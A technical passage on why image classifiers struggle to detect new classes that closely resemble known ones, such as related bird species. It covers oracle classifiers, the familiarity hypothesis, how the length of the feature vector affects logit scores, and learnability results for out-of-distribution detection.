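A detector can also fail to use a relevant difference that the network has extracted. To separate the two problems, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images. They call it an oracle because a real detector has no examples of the unknowns. They attribute the oracle's errors to features that are the same for both groups.

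Li and colleagues applied this test to ImageNet classifiers, with textures, iNaturalist photographs and a collection of new classes called ImageNet-OOD as the unknowns. Even the oracle made many mistakes on the harder sets. With DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, more than 5% error remained on ImageNet-OOD. A nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, and a new network could extract different features from the same photographs, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this error irreducible.

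Li and colleagues built an oracle that used examples of the unknowns to select 32 to 256 directions in feature space, then computed the Mahalanobis distance in those directions alone. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. Ordinary detectors did worse largely because they gave weight to irrelevant features. However, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs worse.

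Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with scanned documents. For each row of the table, Balachandran removed one document type from training and used it as the unknown class. The last column shows the results of a linear classifier trained with examples of that type. Its inputs are 77 numbers that describe how the network's output changes when parts of the network are switched off.

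| Held-out document type | Best of three detectors | Classifier trained with examples of the type |
|---|---|---|
| Memo | 93.7% | 98.5% |
| Form | 91.4% | 96.7% |
| Résumé | 88.8% | 99.2% |
| Scientific | 86.2% | 95.9% |

The gap was larger for a newsgroup about Mac hardware, where the detectors scored between 51% and 60% and the trained classifier scored 88.2%. Balachandran found the same pattern in all 19 settings, which covered documents, text and CIFAR images but no fine-grained bird or aircraft splits.

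Better scores could close part of this gap, but they would have to use information about which differences matter. The related moths in Open-Insect provide this information by showing the network how moths outside the checklist tend to differ from those on it. This may be why they improved detection of new moths when unrelated photographs did not.

### Familiar features that are still present

Dietterich and Guyer propose that logit-based detectors respond mainly to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. A network has no feature for a mark it never learned, but its output can change when the marks it did learn are missing. This familiarity hypothesis explains why near classes are hard to detect, since they have most of the marks the network learned.

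Each feature contributes to a class's logit by its activation multiplied by a weight. In this invented example, four features contribute to the logit for "downy woodpecker":

| Image | Spotted wings | White back | Red patch on the head | Short bill | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downy woodpecker (known) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Hairy woodpecker (new) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Downy woodpecker with its head hidden | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
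| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this case, the network has learned to recognise the downy woodpecker's short bill, but the absence of that one feature in a hairy woodpecker lowers the logit only slightly. A threshold low enough to accept the partly hidden downy woodpecker also accepts the hairy one. The car is easy to reject because it has none of the familiar features.

Several of Dietterich and Guyer's experiments support the hypothesis. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, a typical image from those classes produced activations above 1 in about ten features, compared with six for a typical image from the other four classes. They also trained a network on eight broad categories, such as birds and trains, and tested it on seven others. They identified the features that respond to the object itself by blurring the object in each image from the known categories.

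In the new image with the lowest maximum logit, features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for a drop of 6.2, while the next most important kind of feature accounted for 1.1. Across all 857 new images, the object features explained almost all the variation in the maximum logit. In the new images with the highest maximum logits, these features were even more active than in a typical known image.

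The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a known object makes it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%. The hypothesis further predicts that MLS should outperform the Mahalanobis detector, but the evidence is mixed. MLS scored 73.2% and the Mahalanobis detector 51.5% on the hard ImageNet classes in Dietterich and Guyer's test, but Krumpl and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector did better with a different network. The improvement from auxiliary classes supports this hypothesis and the feature-loss explanation equally well.

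#### The length of the feature vector

Missing features also make the whole feature vector shorter, which is the usual argument for MLS. Leaving out any constant term, the logit of class k is

zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ · ‖f‖ · cos θₖ

where f is the feature vector, wₖ the weights of class k and θₖ the angle between them. Halving the length of f without changing its direction halves every logit. The effect on MSP depends on how confident the classifier was to begin with:

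| Length of f | Logits | MLS | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 4, 2 | 12 | 99.96% |
| 1 | 6, 2, 1 | 6 | 97.6% |
| 0.5 | 3, 1, 0.5 | 3 | 82.1% |

MSP hardly changes with the length of the feature vector while one class dominates, so MLS is better at detecting unknowns whose vectors differ from those of known images mainly in length. But if a new species has nearly all the familiar features, its vector is hardly any shorter and MLS loses this advantage. This fits the results with SmoothOperator, where MLS was ahead on easy splits and MSP was usually slightly ahead on hard ones.

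The argument also assumes that unknown images have shorter feature vectors, which was not true of images of forests and buildings in the networks that classified food.

If the familiarity hypothesis is right, rescoring the same features can bring only limited gains. Features specific to one species should help more. Hierarchy-adversarial training is designed to learn such features, and it raised AUROC for the closest bird relatives by about two points. Dietterich and Guyer suspect that some dependence on familiarity is unavoidable when a network learns its features without examples from new classes.

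### A new class or a difficult photograph?

The partly hidden woodpecker illustrates the main criticism by Li and colleagues, that detectors don't measure the probability that an image shows a new class. Detectors based on logits measure uncertainty about which known label to assign, and those based on features measure distance from the training images. A classifier may give two known species similar scores for a distant photograph of a known warbler, while a clear photograph of a new warbler may strongly resemble just one known species.

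To test this, they selected ImageNet images for which human annotators had accepted more than one label, for example because the picture shows several objects. These images belong to the known classes, but the classifiers were much less certain about them than about other known images. Logit-based detectors separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. By contrast, classifiers were as confident about photographs of striped textures as about known images, so detectors performed close to chance on those textures.

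On the hard CUB split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, AUROC would rise from 79% to an estimated 85% if every photograph of a known bird species scored like those classified correctly. By this measure, difficult photographs of known species account for about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

GRAM largely avoided this confusion on ImageNet, but near unknowns were still the hardest group for it to detect on the food images, so avoiding the confusion doesn't eliminate the overlap.

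#### Why the usual remedies fall short

Li and colleagues argue that several popular improvements still measure the wrong quantity. One is to separate uncertainty that comes from an ambiguous image from uncertainty that comes from limited training data. For a collection of plausible networks, the total uncertainty H(p̄) splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(pₘ) + disagreement between the networks

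Here pₘ is the prediction of network m, p̄ is the average prediction, and H is entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Disagreement should reveal unfamiliar images because plausible networks may differ where they have no training data. But the disagreement would vanish with unlimited images of known classes, since only one network would remain plausible, even though new classes would still exist. In a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, adding training data made detection worse.

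This limiting case doesn't make ensembles useless in practice, since five networks with MLS detected new iNaturalist birds slightly better than one.

Another option is to add an "unknown" class to the classifier. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble those examples, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

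Modelling the known images directly doesn't show how new classes will differ from them. Suppose a bird's wing measurement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for known species and 2 for new ones. A perfect model of the known birds gives values near 0 the highest familiarity scores, so it ranks a known bird at −2 as less familiar than a new one at 1. Its AUROC is 86%. Ranking smaller values as more familiar would raise the AUROC to 92%, but only someone who knows that new species have larger measurements would choose that rule.

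#### How far the criticism reaches

A detector's score does not always track the probability that an image belongs to a new class, but the evidence does not show that the two are unrelated. MSP still ranks a known bird above a new species in 77% of pairs. The clearest failures come from networks with only two or three known classes, which need far fewer features than a classifier of a hundred bird species. Li and colleagues recommend pretraining on many classes, but expect this to solve only part of the problem.

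In response to the paper, Balachandran distinguishes its conceptual problem from a mistake in building a benchmark. A detector had an AUROC of 32.6% on memos, far below chance. The network had learned memos as a known class, and the reference data that defined "familiar" still included them, so accepting them was correct. After Balachandran removed memos from the training and reference data and retrained the network, the same detector scored 91.1%.

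Balachandran suggests suspecting this mistake when a classifier trained with examples of the supposed unknowns separates them almost perfectly but every ordinary detector scores below 65%. Among 24 standard image benchmarks, only the test of a CIFAR-100 classifier on CIFAR-10 met both conditions, and Balachandran attributes that case to real difficulty. The mistake is therefore unlikely to explain why near classes are harder to detect in general.

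### What the photograph and the label can't settle

Some new species look the same as a known species in photographs, at least from certain angles, and some test images are mislabeled. No detector can fully overcome either problem, but a short calculation shows how common these problems would have to be to explain the observed scores.

Suppose a share e of the images labelled as new are indistinguishable from known images, and a detector separates all the others perfectly. The indistinguishable images win half of their comparisons, so the highest possible AUROC is 1 − e/2. At the usual threshold, 95% of them also pass as known:

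| Indistinguishable share of new images | Highest AUROC | Highest TNR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 90.5% |
| 46% | 77.0% | 56.3% |

About one in ten insect species on Barro Colorado Island was externally identical to a sister species. Even if all those sister species were among the known classes, a detector could still reach an AUROC of 95%. Ambiguous photographs and wrong labels would have to affect almost half of the new birds to explain MSP's AUROC of 77.1%, and even then TNR95 would be far higher than the observed 22.4%.

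Wrong labels among the known images can lower TNR95 more. Suppose 4% of the images labelled as known actually show new species. A perfect detector can reject all of these and still accept 95% of the images labelled as known. If the share is 6%, it has to accept a sixth of the mislabelled images to reach 95%. It then also accepts about a sixth of the correctly labelled new birds, so TNR95 drops to 83%, while AUROC would still be 97%.

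Experiments with other methods also suggest that photographs contain more information than MSP uses. For example, checking the parts of each bird raised a CLIP detector's AUROC on CUB photographs from 75.4% to 95.2%. CLIP may have seen many of these species during training, but the result still shows that most of the photographs were not hopelessly ambiguous.

The network that could tell 12 wheat varieties apart showed that human performance isn't a firm limit either. When a photograph lacks the necessary detail, other evidence is needed, such as a second photograph, a recording of the bird's song or a DNA barcode. Better features and scores can't recover the missing detail, and more training photographs with the same limitation won't help.

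### What learnability theory says about overlap

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study whether any algorithm can learn to detect unknowns from known images alone. They call detection learnable if the algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible error, which may be above zero, as the number of training images grows. This must hold for every combination of known and unknown images under consideration.

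An invented pair of woodpeckers shows why overlap is a problem. Suppose the bill is clearly visible in 80% of photographs of each species:

| Species | Short bill | Bill unclear | Long bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known woodpecker | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| New woodpecker | 0% | 20% | 80% |

If the detector accepts the unclear photographs, it misses 20% of the new birds, and if it rejects them, it wrongly flags 20% of the known ones. When a share α of the test images show new birds, the total error is 0.2α for accepting and 0.2(1 − α) for rejecting. Accepting is much better at α = 1% (0.2% error against 19.8%), while rejecting is better at α = 90% (2% against 18%).

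Photographs of the known woodpecker contain no information about α, so an algorithm trained on them alone can't choose the right rule for every case. Fang and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition for learnability. Let R_in and R_out be the error rates on known and unknown images, and let inf denote the lowest value that any available rule achieves:

inf [(1 − α) R_in + α R_out] = (1 − α) inf R_in + α inf R_out

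In the example, the right-hand side is zero because accepting everything makes no errors on known birds and rejecting everything makes none on new ones. The left-hand side is 0.1 at α = 50% because no single rule avoids both kinds of error. The condition fails, so detection isn't learnable in this sense. An algorithm can still detect the new woodpecker whenever its bill is visible, but it can't guarantee the best trade-off.

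AUROC doesn't depend on α, but overlap is still a problem for it. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best ranking of images can depend on which unknowns appear. The ideal ranking for one new woodpecker may not be ideal for another that shares different features with the known species. If we don't know in advance which woodpecker will appear, we can't guarantee that an algorithm will achieve the best AUROC for whichever one appears.

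#### How a gap between classes helps

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that learning from known images does not always succeed, even if no image could belong to both the known and unknown groups. Unknown images could lie arbitrarily close to known ones, and no finite training set would be enough to locate the boundary exactly.

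Detection is learnable if every unknown image lies more than a fixed distance τ from every possible known image. The detector can then accept any image within τ of a training image and reject everything else. It never accepts an unknown image, and it wrongly rejects fewer known ones as the training set grows. This is close to how the nearest-neighbour detector works.

The result helps explain the difference between near and far classes. There may be a wide gap between cars and the known birds, but a narrow one or none between a new warbler and those birds. More data can make up for a narrow gap, but the amount needed may be enormous. Halving τ means covering the known region with balls of half the radius, which takes roughly 2ᵐ times as many balls in m dimensions, or about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. Better features could help more by widening the gap or by describing the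 birds with fewer dimensions.

These theorems concern guarantees over whole families of possible unknowns, so they can't be used to predict the AUROC on a particular set of birds. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) also proves that no method can guarantee a result better than chance without some assumption about the unknowns. It is reasonable to assume a wide gap when cars are shown to a bird classifier. For new species, it is more realistic to assume that they differ from known species in much the same ways as known species differ from each other. This holds for many birds, but not for species that differ only in their song or DNA.
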